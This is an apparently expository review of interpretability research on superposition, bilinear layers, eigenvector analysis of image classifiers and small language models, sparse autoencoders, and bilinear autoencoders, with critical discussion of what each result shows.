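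The same scheme works with squares. If the two weights are u and l, adding and subtracting the group averages leaves 2(u − l)²x₁x₂, plus noise, for any bias. A bilinear layer could therefore implement the circuit, but the experiment does not show that training one would produce it. The ReLU networks began to learn cruder solutions when ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, especially when they had no more hidden units than inputs.

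The networks did not give each AND its own unit, even when there were as many units as pairs. Averaging over many shared units apparently worked well enough that training did not separate the ANDs. Hidden units can therefore be polysemantic even in a layer wide enough to avoid sharing.

### A false positive

A toy network can also appear to compute in superposition when it does not. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a network with 100 sparse inputs and only 50 ReLU units. Each output had to equal the corresponding input plus the ReLU of that input. A fixed random matrix assigned the inputs 100 nearly perpendicular directions in a 1,000-dimensional space and combined them into one vector. As in a transformer, a residual connection added this vector to the output of the hidden layer.

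A simple solution computes 50 of the ReLU functions exactly and ignores the others. Each ignored function has an average loss of about 0.1667, so the average loss per feature is 0.0833. The trained network had a lower loss than this on sparse inputs and responded about equally to all 100 features, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 units.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the random directions. Because these are not exactly perpendicular, the residual connection returns each input with small amounts of the others mixed in. The hidden layer can lower the loss by correcting that error. They showed that the set-up is equivalent to training a plain one-layer network on the target

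ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the mixing matrix M contains the errors to correct. This let them change the mixing without changing anything else:

- With M = 0, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs.
- Random mixing matrices with entries of about 0.02 restored the advantage.
- Larger entries lowered the loss further, up to a size of about 0.03.
- A network trained with mixing went back to the simple solution's loss as soon as they fine-tuned it without mixing.

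If the network had been computing 100 ReLU functions, it should have kept its advantage without the mixing. The directions its hidden units read from and wrote to also lay mostly in a 50-dimensional subspace determined by M. A network that Bhagat and colleagues built by hand from M alone beat the simple solution, though it did not match the trained network. The title includes "probably" because they had not fully worked out the mechanism.

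Bilinear layers in language models could be misread in a similar way. Features that overlap in the residual stream interfere with one another, and an MLP can lower the loss by correcting this interference. Its hidden units would then respond to many features without computing a separate function of each. To correct the error in this toy task, a bilinear layer would need biases or a common component in its inputs, because Mx changes sign with x.

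### The loss function

*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), a follow-up, did find sharing in a version of this network without the residual connection, where there was nothing to correct. Each of the 100 inputs was active 2% of the time. When trained on the usual squared error, the network still computed half of the functions and ignored the rest. When trained to minimise the average fourth power of the error instead, it computed all 100 about equally well. The simple solution's loss on that measure was about 28 times as high.

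In the new solution, each feature used five to seven hidden units, and each unit was used by 10 to 12 features. To test whether the set of active units identifies a feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one feature to the units of a second feature. In every case, the strongest output was then the second feature's. When they replaced the trained weights with a pattern that had only three adjustable numbers, but kept the assignment of features to units, the loss rose by only about 13%.

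Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 produced similar solutions, so the result isn't specific to 4. A small example shows why squared error is different. Suppose a bilinear layer with one hidden unit should output x₁² and x₂² separately, and only one input is active at a time, with strength 1. The unit can compute only x₁², which gives an error of 1 when x₂ is active, or it can compute (x₁ + x₂)² and send half of the result to each output, which gives an error of ½ in both outputs whichever input is active. Summed over the two cases, the squared errors total 1 in both designs, but the fourth powers total 1 for the unshared design and only ¼ for the shared one.

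More generally, suppose N features each have their own output and only one is active at a time. The layer's responses form an N × N matrix of rank at most H, the number of hidden units, and the target is the identity matrix. The total squared error is therefore at least N − H, and the layer reaches this minimum by computing H features and ignoring the rest. The same bound holds for ReLU units without biases. Sharing hidden units among features cannot reduce the squared error on such inputs, so unsurprisingly, training under squared error did not produce it.

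This bound is consistent with the results of Scherlis and colleagues, who found sharing under squared error. Their network summed everything into one output, so a feature active alone could not leak into another feature's output. Whether sharing is worthwhile in a bilinear layer therefore depends on how many outputs the layer must keep separate and how heavily the loss penalizes large errors, as well as on sparsity. Language models train on cross-entropy rather than either of these losses, so the toy results do not show which case applies to them.

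### Bilinear image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues trained bilinear networks on two standard sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Each network had a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear output that scored each of the ten classes. The researchers computed the eigenvectors for each class score and converted them into images.

For digits, the top eigenvector usually showed either a stroke typical of the digit or nearly the whole digit. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detected the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors were less intuitive but mostly showed evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. For clothing, the top eigenvectors responded to particular edges, like the gap between trouser legs.

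Few of the 512 eigenvectors for each digit mattered. In earlier networks with 300 dimensions, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg kept ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than 1% in accuracy. In the later experiments, keeping only a handful lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

The top eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9 for networks of the same size. The similarity was higher for larger networks. Nearly equal eigenvalues would have made the eigenvectors vary between runs, so this consistency suggests that the largest eigenvalues are well separated. It doesn't show that the eigenvectors are monosemantic, because a mixture of features can also recur in every run.

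### Noise and weight decay

The eigenvectors were much harder to interpret without regularisation (changes to training that discourage overfitting). Unregularised networks relied on isolated, rarely lit pixels near the edge of the image. Adding random noise to the input during training removed most of this reliance. In the earlier networks, adding noise to every layer also raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%.

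The effect of noise on the number of eigenvectors is less clear, because Pearce and colleagues contradict themselves. They write in the main text that more input noise produces a spectrum of lower rank, but they report in the appendix that noise increased the number of important eigenvectors, although each one covered fewer pixels. They estimated this number by dividing the square of the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values by the sum of their squares, which gives m for m equal values. The appendix is more reliable because it reports the measurement. Weight decay reduced the number of important eigenvectors but left the leading ones largely unchanged.

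The overfitting shows an advantage of analysing weights. Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors of an unregularised network to design a pattern confined to edge pixels that are lit in fewer than 1% of the images. Adding this pattern to images made the network misclassify them. An analysis based on typical activations could easily have missed those pixels because they so rarely contribute.

### A task with a known rule

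Pearce and colleagues also tested eigendecomposition on a task from a public interpretability challenge. The label was "true" if an image resembled a particular picture of a 1, or that picture with black and white reversed, and "false" otherwise. They trained a bilinear network on these labels and decomposed the difference between its two output scores.

One eigenvalue was large and positive, and the rest were close to zero. Its eigenvector looked like the target picture and was sufficient for the task alone. Two weaker eigenvectors seemed to fit chance patterns in the training data and disappeared with stronger regularisation. The network needed a bias because it had to learn a threshold for "similar". Other researchers had already worked out the rule from the challenge's original network, but they needed the data set and a hint. Pearce and colleagues worked it out from the weights alone,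 though they used a different architecture.

This is good evidence that the method can find a rule without being given it. But the rule suits the method unusually well. Squaring makes a direction respond equally to a pattern and its negative, which is roughly what the label requires, so one eigenvector can capture the whole task. That leaves no other important feature for it to overlap or tie with.

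### Signs of sharing in the digit networks

Some eigenvectors in the ordinary digit classifiers had more than one meaning. In the earlier networks, the three images that most activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg expect the top negative eigenvector to cancel this response, because it detects a horizontal line in the middle of the image, which a 4 has and a 1 lacks. An analyst has to read the two eigenvectors together to get "a vertical stroke without a crossbar". Another eigenvector for the digit 1 had positive and negative parts that showed 1s with different slants.

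Negative eigenvectors can also determine the network's output. In one example from the later networks, a badly drawn 5 activated the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The network classified it as a 5 because the negative eigenvectors suppressed the other digits more. In a two-layer network, the strongest positive path for a 6 responded to sharp, specific lines, while the strongest negative path responded to vague shapes resembling a 6. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg suggest that the network uses the difference to reject images that merely look like a 6.

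Higher-order SVD grouped several digits together. Its top direction separated vertical from horizontal lines, with 1, 4 and 7 on one side and 5 most clearly on the other. The next direction depended on which way the top stroke ran. These groups could be superposition, but 1, 4 and 7 share a vertical stroke, so the network may instead have a single feature for that stroke and use it for all three digits.

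When Pearce and colleagues instead shifted the training images by up to seven pixels in each direction, the rank went up, and similar patterns appeared in several eigenvectors at different positions. One direction in pixel space can only match a stroke in one place, so the network uses many directions to represent what people would describe as one feature, "a top stroke, wherever it is".

Eigenvectors for different digits also overlapped enough that Pearce and colleagues needed a pseudoinverse to target one of them. The resulting pattern for one eigenvector of the digit 3 no longer looked like a 3, although the eigenvector did. Adding such patterns to images still reduced accuracy far more than adding the same pixels in random order. The eigenvectors probably overlap because different digits contain similar strokes. Lack of room is not the cause, since ten directions fit easily in 512 dimensions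 without overlapping.

### Little pressure on capacity

These classifiers therefore have polysemantic eigenvectors, but there is little sign that superposition caused them. Ten eigenvectors for each of ten digits make 100 directions, which fit easily in 300 or 512 dimensions. Strokes are also common in images of digits, unlike most of the properties that a language model might track. In the quadratic toy network, features shared dimensions only when dimensions were scarce and features were sparse, and neither condition seems to hold in the digit classifiers. Pearce and colleagues found that dropout, a regularisation method, had almost no effect on their eigenvectors, but they suspect that it would matter more in larger networks or those with less spare capacity.

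Narrower networks would be a harder test. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg trained some with only 30 dimensions, where 100 directions would have to overlap. The top eigenvectors of these networks had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.6 with those of the 300-dimensional networks, and the matching images still looked alike. This is encouraging for the leading patterns, but a small network can also lose weaker patterns instead of representing them in overlapping directions. Similarity scores for the top eigenvectors do not distinguish between these outcomes.

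### Varying superposition directly

Sharkey's proposed penalty on the size of Wx would test the role of superposition more directly. He also suggested setting a hard limit on this factor, either by making W low-rank, so that Wx depends on only a few input directions, or by rounding the entries of Wx to a few allowed values. He did not run these experiments. Pearce and colleagues, with Sharkey as a co-author, varied noise, weight decay, dropout and changes to the images in their digit classifiers, but did not limit one factor alone. Weight decay comes closest, but it acts on both factors at once.

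A strong penalty on Wx could hurt performance even if the layer had not used superposition, because an almost linear layer computes less. Rounding Wx would make the layer no longer bilinear, so it could no longer be rewritten exactly as a tensor.

A rank limit could even increase sharing. If W has rank r, each interaction matrix has at most 2r nonzero eigenvalues, so each output can use fewer directions. But Scherlis and colleagues' network shared dimensions because it had to fit six features into a matrix of rank three, and a network under Sharkey's limit might do the same if its features are sparse. If researchers first ran the experiment on a task with known features, they could calculate each feature's capacity from the weights and see whether the limit reduced or increased sharing.

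## Language models: reading features through the weights

A language model has to track far more properties of its input than a digit classifier, and most of them are rare. Toy networks share dimensions under these conditions. Having so many rare features also makes them harder to study, because nobody has a full list. To read interaction coefficients from the weights, an analyst first needs candidate features. In a one-layer model, these can come from the vocabulary. For deeper models, Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders.

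### Words as features in a one-layer model

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg trained a transformer with one attention layer and one bilinear layer on TinyStories. It had 22 million parameters, 1,024 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens (words and pieces of words). Because the model had no normalisation or biases, the input to the bilinear layer was the sum of the current token's embedding and the embeddings of tokens in the text so far, as transformed by eight attention heads. Each token therefore has nine directions, one from the direct path and one from each head, all computed directly from the weights. This gives 36,864 directions in a 1,024-dimensional space. If each one counts as a feature, the input is in superposition by construction.

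The largest interaction coefficients were still readable. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg looked at skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token and the current token together predict the next one. With the quotation mark as the next token, they ranked the coefficients between earlier tokens, as transformed by one of the attention heads, and current tokens. Of the top 100, 99 paired a verb such as "say", "shout" or "whisper" with a comma or colon. They found this pattern without using any text or a learned dictionary.

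The coefficient of a token with itself shows how the layer changes the prediction after that token. The layer mostly helped with tokens that have several sensible continuations, like "pre", which can begin "precisely", "prepare" or "prefer". But some strange pairs of tokens also had high values. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg suggest noise or the low rank of the interaction matrices as possible causes and leave the question open. Some strange pairs are to be expected, because the layer's effect on all 4,096 possible next tokens passes through 1,024 dimensions, so raising the right continuations also changes the scores of some wrong ones.

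One eigenvector for the output "swim" responded to aquatic animals as subjects, and another responded to water in other settings, such as rain, puddles and baths. The strongest negative eigenvector lowered the score of "swim" in contexts full of swimming words, and other output tokens had a similar eigenvector. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg suspect that these negative eigenvectors cancel crude predictions already in the residual stream. If so, they act like the hidden layer that corrected mixing errors in the toy network.

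### Rewriting the tensor in learned features

Single tokens are no longer enough to describe the input at a middle layer of a deeper model, so Pearce and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations entering and leaving the bilinear layers of three deeper transformers. One had six layers and about 33 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories. The other two were trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. One of these had 12 layers and 162 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 335 million parameters. Each SAE kept only its 30 most active dictionary entries, and most of the dictionaries had four entries per dimension.

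Every entry has two directions. The SAE uses the encoder direction to measure how active the entry is, and adds the decoder direction to its reconstruction. To find out what activates an output entry, the researchers computed the interaction matrix Q for its encoder direction and wrote the layer's input as a sum of decoder directions fᵢ from the input dictionary, with strengths aᵢ. The strength of the output entry is then

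ReLU(Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ fᵢᵀQfⱼ).

Only 30 input entries are active on any one input, so at most 465 of the 2.1 million coefficients from a 2,048-entry dictionary contribute.

To study an ordinary MLP layer, analysts often train a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates the layer, and read the transcoder's weights instead of the layer's own. Shi and colleagues point out that conclusions from those weights apply to the original layer only as far as the imitation is accurate. With a bilinear layer, analysts can read the coefficients directly from the layer's own weights, so they don't need a transcoder.

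The dictionaries still introduce an error. If an SAE reconstructs the input x as x̂ and misses a remainder r, the output is

x̂ᵀQx̂ + 2x̂ᵀQr + rᵀQr,

and the rewritten tensor covers only the first term. A remainder with 15% of the input's squared length has 39% of its length, so the other two terms can matter. Shi and colleagues describe circuits built from SAE features in an ordinary language model, where removing the remainders severely disrupted the model. There is also a mismatch in the formula. It uses a ReLU, but these SAEs keep the 30 strongest entries, so whether an entry counts as active also depends on its competitors.

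### The negation circuit

The most detailed example is the pair of opposed negation features discussed earlier, from layer 4 of the TinyStories model. Pearce and colleagues call the one that promotes words like "good" the "not-good" feature and the one that promotes words like "bad" the "not-bad" feature. Their decoder directions have a cosine of −0.975, so they lie almost on a single line, but the SAE needs two features to represent them because its activations cannot be negative.

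The largest coefficients for the not-good feature form an AND. Input features that promote negative words have large positive coefficients with features for negation words, but features in both groups have almost no interaction with themselves, so neither group can activate the output alone. If the input features promote "bad" and the current word is "not", the layer promotes "good" instead. The one positive-sentiment feature among the top interactions has coefficients of the opposite sign.

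The interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. As with any product of two features, the eigenvectors are roughly a sum and a difference. To see how they work together, suppose that a feature promoting "bad" has read-outs of 0.30 on the positive eigenvector and 0.29 on the negative one, and that a feature for "not" has read-outs of 0.30 and −0.29. A feature promoting "good" points the opposite way from the one for "bad". These read-outs are invented, but the eigenvalues are the measured ones:

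| Active features, each with strength 1 | Term from positive eigenvector | Term from negative eigenvector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bad" | 0.056 | −0.056 | 0.00 |
| "not" | 0.056 | −0.056 | 0.00 |
| "bad" and "not" | 0.223 | 0 | 0.22 |
| "good" and "not" | 0 | −0.222 | −0.22 |

The last row suggests how one mechanism can serve both output features. Reversing an output direction reverses the sign of its interaction matrix, so if the encoder directions for not-good and not-bad are also nearly opposite, a total of −0.22 for not-good would be about 0.22 for not-bad.

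Each of the two eigenvectors responds about equally to sentiment and negation features, so neither has a simple meaning by itself. When Pearce and colleagues plotted the input SAE features in the plane of these eigenvectors, the sentiment and negation features formed separate clusters. An analyst needs the SAE features to understand the circuit, because the eigenvectors define the plane but don't show which directions in it correspond to sentiment and negation.

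But some evidence for these names came from outside the dictionary. Pearce and colleagues also plotted the difference between the model's output directions for "bad" and "good", and the layer's input when the text was only "not". Both coincided with the clusters. Someone who had guessed the right words could therefore have labelled the plane without an SAE, though the words are much easier to guess once the answer is known.

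Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, so it shows that readable circuits can exist but not how common they are. Their evidence consists of weights and correlations. They do not report removing the interactions to see whether the model stops reversing sentiment after "not".

### What the top eigenvectors leave out

Pearce and colleagues approximated the activation of the not-good feature using only the two outlying eigenvectors, with a correlation of 0.66 overall and 0.76 for large activations.

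The two outliers appear to account for only about a fifth of the sum of the interaction matrix's squared eigenvalues. Pearce and colleagues report that typical coefficients between different input features had a standard deviation of 0.004. If the features behave like random unit vectors in 512 dimensions, this standard deviation equals the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, divided by 512. The squared eigenvalues then add up to about 4.2, of which the two outliers contribute 0.82. This estimate is crude because real features are not random, but it suggests that the matrix has many small components as well as two large ones, rather than a true rank of two.

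The small coefficients can also add up. With 30 active input features of strength 1, there are 435 pairs of different features. If their coefficients have random signs and a typical size of 0.004, the pairs together typically contribute about ±0.17 to the output. A single pair needs a coefficient well above 0.08 to stand out from this background. That would help explain why two eigenvectors work best for large activations. Some of the background may be interference from superposition and some may be useful small adjustments, but a coefficient's size does not show which it is.

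Pearce and colleagues then tested many output features in all three deeper models, in layers about two-thirds of the way through. The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and most features had a correlation above 0.75 with two. The squared correlation is the share of the variation that the approximation explains after the best rescaling, so 0.65 corresponds to 42% and 0.75 to 56%. This is impressive for one or two directions out of several hundred, but much of the variation remains unexplained.

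They calculated these correlations only over inputs on which the output feature was active. This is reasonable for studying large activations, because features are usually inactive and the inactive inputs would otherwise dominate the result. Pearce and colleagues describe the approximation on inactive inputs as mostly noise. But the restriction leaves out false positives, where the approximation is large and the feature is inactive. Suppose a feature is active on 100 out of 100,000 inputs, and an approximation gives the right value on all 100 but equally large values on 300 others. Its correlation over active inputs is 1, even though three quarters of its large values are false positives.

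Superposition would be expected to cause false alarms. When two unrelated input features have an unwanted coefficient, the error is clearest on inputs where the output should be zero. The reported correlations therefore support the claim that a few directions drive strong activations, but they are a poor test of interference. A better test would count how often the approximation is large while the feature is inactive.

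### Dependence on the dictionary

The low-rank result also depends on how long the SAE was trained. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the output of layer 12 in their largest model, doubling the number of training steps each time. These dictionaries had 16 entries per dimension instead of four. The table shows the results, with correlations based on two eigenvectors. "Loss recovered" is the fraction of the model's performance that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, so 1 would mean all of it.

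| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

More training barely improved the SAEs' reconstruction, but it more than tripled the correlation. The SAEs with less training had two distinct groups of features, one that two eigenvectors approximated well and one that they approximated badly. With more training, the distribution shifted towards the well-approximated group. How often a feature was active had little to do with how well the eigenvectors approximated it.

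One possible explanation is that an SAE's encoder directions still mix several features early in training. The interaction matrix for a mixture is a weighted sum of the matrices for its features, so mixing two output features that each need two eigenvectors can produce a matrix that needs four. Separating the features would then lower the rank, even if the mixed directions already reconstructed the activations well. Pearce and colleagues describe the change as a hidden transition near convergence but do not test what causes it.

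Whatever the cause, two dictionaries with almost the same reconstruction error can make the same weights look very different. An analyst using the first SAE in the table would probably conclude that the layer is not low-rank. Even the last SAE's result may not be final, because the correlation was still rising and a third of the loss remained unrecovered. Its mean correlation of 0.59 with two eigenvectors is also below the average of about 0.65 that the main experiments reached with one. The larger dictionary may partly explain this gap, but the two sets of SAEs may also have differed in how close they were to convergence.

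### Two readings of the low rank

Pearce and colleagues conclude that weight-based interpretability is viable, even for large language models. Their case is stronger than the correlations alone suggest. An SAE is trained on a layer's outputs without using the layer's weights, yet the weights looked simpler along the SAE's directions as training went on. There would be little reason to expect this if the directions were arbitrary, so it is evidence that at least some of them matter to the computation.

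Working from weights may also allow guarantees that hold on all inputs, even those unlike anything in the training data. If an analyst keeps two eigenvectors, the error on an input x is at most the magnitude of the third-largest eigenvalue times the squared length of x. Pearce and colleagues suggest that such bounds could support safety claims, though they do not calculate one for a language model. The bounds also would not cover the SAE's reconstruction error.

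Pearce and colleagues could not explain the negation circuit from the eigenvectors alone. They first had to train dictionaries with four times as many entries as dimensions. This allows a more sceptical reading, since one would expect to need such dictionaries if the layer's inputs and outputs were still in superposition.

A layer without superposition would also have needed an SAE. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so even 512 perpendicular features could point along any set of perpendicular axes, and eigenvectors would still mix those features wherever the layer multiplied them together. The need for an SAE therefore shows that this kind of weight analysis does not determine the feature directions, not that there are more features than dimensions.

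The low rank is not evidence against superposition either, because each correlation describes a single output, and superposition is a property of all the features together.

### What a sparse autoencoder can establish

Counting interpretable dictionary entries does not settle whether a model uses superposition, because researchers choose the size of a dictionary before training it. Finding 2,048 interpretable entries in a 512-dimensional space therefore does not show that the model has four times as many features as dimensions. Barez and colleagues note that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues likewise write that a dictionary's extra width provides candidate directions but does not establish that they are the model's own features.

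A small example shows how extra entries can arise. Suppose a plane contains only two features, "French" and "dog", in perpendicular directions, so there is no superposition. An SAE can describe an input that has both features with two entries. If it adds a third entry for "French text about a dog", halfway between them, it can describe the same input with one. Training favors descriptions with few active entries, so the SAE may learn the third direction. An analyst would then find three interpretable, overlapping directions in the plane, even though the network has only two features.

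SAEs can also split one general feature into several narrower ones. The negation circuit may contain an example, since several input entries promote negative words and lie close together in the plane of the top eigenvectors. They therefore have nearly the same effect on this computation. They may differ in directions that matter elsewhere, so the plot does not prove that they are duplicates, but they should not automatically count as separate features.

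The number of dictionary entries is also inflated by pairs, such as not-good and not-bad, that point in opposite directions along the same line. In *If you're interpreting less than 1B parameter models*, Logan Riggs argues that all gated layers, including bilinear ones, tend to produce such pairs because a hidden unit can write its output direction with either sign. If every entry in the 2,048-entry dictionary had an opposite, there would be 1,024 lines in 512 dimensions, which would halve the apparent superposition but not remove it.

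Even a perfect reconstruction would not prove that an SAE had found the right directions. Shi and colleagues explain that identifying them requires assumptions about how sparse the features are and how they occur together, and that one relevant theorem covers only dictionaries with no more features than the space has dimensions. They also distinguish the claim that a feature is present in the activations from the stronger claim that the network uses it, which requires an intervention to establish. The coefficients of a bilinear layer show exactly how the layer would respond to a direction, but not whether the direction corresponds to a real property or whether later layers use the result.

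Some evidence for superposition does not rely on an SAE. Shi and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, who looked for neurons in ordinary language models that detect particular compound words. In early layers, single neurons responded to a target phrase but also to unrelated phrases. The sum of three neurons picked out one target almost perfectly from the other word combinations the researchers observed. This fits superposition well, because the three neurons all respond to the target but differ in their other responses. But Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that the models had more features than neurons. A similar test on the hidden units of a bilinear layer would be useful and would need labelled text but no learned dictionary.

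### Larger and converted models

Most existing language models have an activation function in their gates, so these methods do not apply to them directly. Pearce and colleagues therefore tried converting one. Swish, the activation function in a SwiGLU layer, has a parameter β:

Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(βx).

At β = 1, an input of 2 gives 1.76 and an input of −2 gives −0.24, so the function almost blocks negative values. At β = 0, the sigmoid is always ½, so the same inputs give 1 and −1. The function is now linear, so the layer is bilinear, and the output matrix P can absorb the factor of ½. Hidden units that were nearly off for negative gate values now write their output direction with the opposite sign, and the model needs further training to adjust.

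Pearce and colleagues converted the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama by lowering β to zero over 120 million tokens of web text, then training for another 280 million. Because TinyLlama had originally learned from different data, they gave a control model the same additional training without changing β. The converted model's final loss was about 0.05 higher than the control's, which corresponds to about 5% higher perplexity, a standard measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token. The additional training used about 0.013% as many tokens as the original training.

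In an earlier experiment with about 105 million tokens, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg compared lowering β gradually with setting it to zero at the start. Both runs reached the same loss, so the gradual schedule may not matter much.

These experiments show that a model can lose its activation function without losing much performance, but not that it keeps the same features. The two papers report only the loss of the converted models, not their eigenvectors or interaction coefficients. Further training might preserve the original circuits or replace them with new ones that predict text about as well. Training SAEs on the model before and after conversion and comparing their directions would help distinguish these outcomes. Without such a comparison, an explanation of the converted model does not necessarily apply to the original.

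Another approach works on existing models, such as Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, without retraining them. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) fixes the Swish factor of a SwiGLU layer at its value on one chosen input. The rest of the layer is then linear, and the resulting matrix reproduces the layer's output exactly on that input. The matrix is different for every input, so the analyst has to run the model to find out which linear map to study. Sharkey described the same problem for ReLU layers.

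Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, studied SAE features in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, two families of ordinary gated models. They interpreted the features from weights instead of activation data and checked their claims by removing features from the model. They criticise the usual assumption that every SAE feature has a semantic explanation, because some features may have a computational role that comes from the SAE's training objective. The same concern applies to a rewritten bilinear tensor, whose coefficients may link entries that represent no property of the text. Although the interpretation needs no activations, the SAEs learned their features from them.

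Larger bilinear models are also available to study, because Riggs released the 500-million-parameter models from the performance test in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*. In *If you're interpreting less than 1B parameter models*, Riggs calls bilinear models easier to interpret but reports still being unable to interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small (roughly 120 million parameters).

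## Learned dictionaries of quadratic forms

The entries of a learned dictionary can overlap, unlike eigenvectors, and they need not be single directions. In a bilinear autoencoder, each entry is a quadratic form xᵀAx, where A is a symmetric matrix. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) trained such dictionaries on the activations of a 600-million-parameter language model, and Dooms and colleagues developed the method further in 2026.

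Both papers decompose the activations of ordinary language models, not the weights of a bilinear layer, so they bear only indirectly on whether superposition survives there. They are still relevant because an interaction matrix also defines a quadratic form, and an analyst who replaces its eigenvectors with a learned dictionary will have to choose among entries of the same kind.

### Reconstructing products of activations

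An SAE rebuilds the activation vector x. A bilinear autoencoder rebuilds the matrix xxᵀ, which holds the product of every pair of coordinates:

1. The encoder computes a strength zᵢ = xᵀAᵢx for each dictionary entry.
2. The decoder multiplies each matrix Aᵢ by its strength and adds up the results.
3. The error is the sum of squared differences between this total and xxᵀ, divided by the sum of the squared entries of xxᵀ.
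4. Training adjusts the matrices to reduce the error plus a sparsity penalty.

Each dictionary entry uses the same matrix for encoding and decoding. Dooms and colleagues found that separate decoder matrices did not improve the reconstruction.

For example, take x = (2, 1), so that xxᵀ has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1). A dictionary with the single entry x₁² has a matrix A with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). The entry's strength is 4, and the decoder returns rows (4, 0) and (0, 0). The squared differences add up to 9 and the squared entries of xxᵀ to 25, so the error is 9/25 = 0.36.

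For activations with 1,024 dimensions, xxᵀ has more than a million entries for every token. The autoencoder never has to build it, because the squared differences add up to

Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢzⱼKᵢⱼ − 2 Σᵢ zᵢ² + |x|⁴,

where Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of Aᵢ and Aⱼ, treated as long lists of numbers. In the example, this gives 16 − 32 + 25 = 9. The table K is the same for all tokens and is cheap to compute. If each entry is a product of two read-outs, (lᵢᵀx)(rᵢᵀx), then Kᵢⱼ is just (lᵢ·lⱼ)(rᵢ·rⱼ).

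The 2026 dictionaries have 8,192 entries, eight for each dimension of x, but xxᵀ has 64 times as many distinct products (524,800). An SAE with more entries than dimensions could copy its input perfectly if nothing made it sparse, whereas a bilinear autoencoder of this size has to leave out most of the lifted space. The bilinear autoencoder also loses the overall sign of x, because x and −x have the same products.

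### Sparsity without a cutoff

An SAE sets most of its entries to exactly zero. A bilinear autoencoder has no activation function, so its sparsity has to come from the penalty. For each entry, the penalty measures how evenly the strengths spread over the n tokens in a batch:

density = (S₁/S₂ − 1) / (√n − 1).

Here S₁ is the sum of the absolute strengths and S₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares, both taken after subtracting an offset the autoencoder learns. The density is 0 if the entry is active on a single token and 1 if it is equally active on every token. In a batch of 8,192 tokens, an entry that is equally active on 1% of them has a density of 0.09. Doubling every strength leaves the density unchanged, so training cannot reduce the penalty by shrinking all the strengths together.

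Dooms and Gauderis lowered the density from 0.6 to 0.2 without worsening reconstruction. This is still a weaker kind of sparsity than an SAE provides. When they kept only the strongest entries for each token and set the rest to zero, they needed more than 500 per token to compete with their other bilinear autoencoders, while the SAE they used for comparison kept 50.

Dooms and colleagues also prove that squares are more selective than linear read-outs. The theorem gives little reason to expect sparser features from squares, because it applies a stricter cutoff to the square. For random vectors of length 1 in 1,024 dimensions, a squared read-out exceeds ½ about 10⁵⁶ times less often than the read-out does, but the square exceeds ½ only when the read-out is above 0.71 or below −0.71. An SAE entry with a cutoff of 0.71 would be active half as often as the square, because it responds to only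 one sign.

### Three assumptions about shape

The 2026 paper compares three restrictions on the matrices, which it calls priors:

| Prior | Dictionary entry | Where the entry is strongly active |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | One square, (wᵀx)² | Beyond either face of a flat slab centred on the origin |
| Composite | A weighted sum of a few squares from a shared list | Outside an ellipsoid, or beyond a hyperboloid if the weights have both signs |
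| Quadratic | Any quadratic form | Beyond any surface that a quadratic form can define |

An SAE entry is active on one side of a flat boundary. Adding the read-outs of two such entries gives a read-out that also has a flat boundary, but adding two squares produces a new shape. For perpendicular features of strengths a and b, a² + b² is large far enough from the origin in their plane, and a² − b² is large when the first feature is present without the second. The sum is closer to an OR, because it already reaches 1 when only one feature is active with strength 1, although Dooms and colleagues call it a detector for both features together.

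The composite prior allows 0.1% of the possible links between the 8,192 entries and a shared list of 16,384 components, or about 16 components per entry on average. Training determines how the links are distributed, so some entries can be much more complicated than others.

The published code implements the atomic prior more loosely than it is defined, giving each atomic entry two read-outs that can differ. An entry can therefore be the product of two features, like a hidden unit of a bilinear layer, and its matrix can have rank 2.

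### Reconstruction in language models

Dooms and colleagues trained the dictionaries on the even-numbered layers of the 800-million-parameter Qwen 3.5. The quadratic prior consistently had the lowest error, followed by the composite prior and then the atomic prior. Results were similar on selected layers of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models with about a billion parameters each. The errors for Llama were much higher, as expected, because its activations have twice as many dimensions and the dictionary was the same size.

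The ordering alone is weak evidence that the activations contain multi-dimensional structure, although they take it as such. An atomic dictionary is a special case of a composite one, which is a special case of a quadratic one, so the best dictionary under a looser prior can never be worse. Only the size of the gaps could be evidence about the model, and judging it requires comparing them with the gaps on data that has no multi-dimensional structure.

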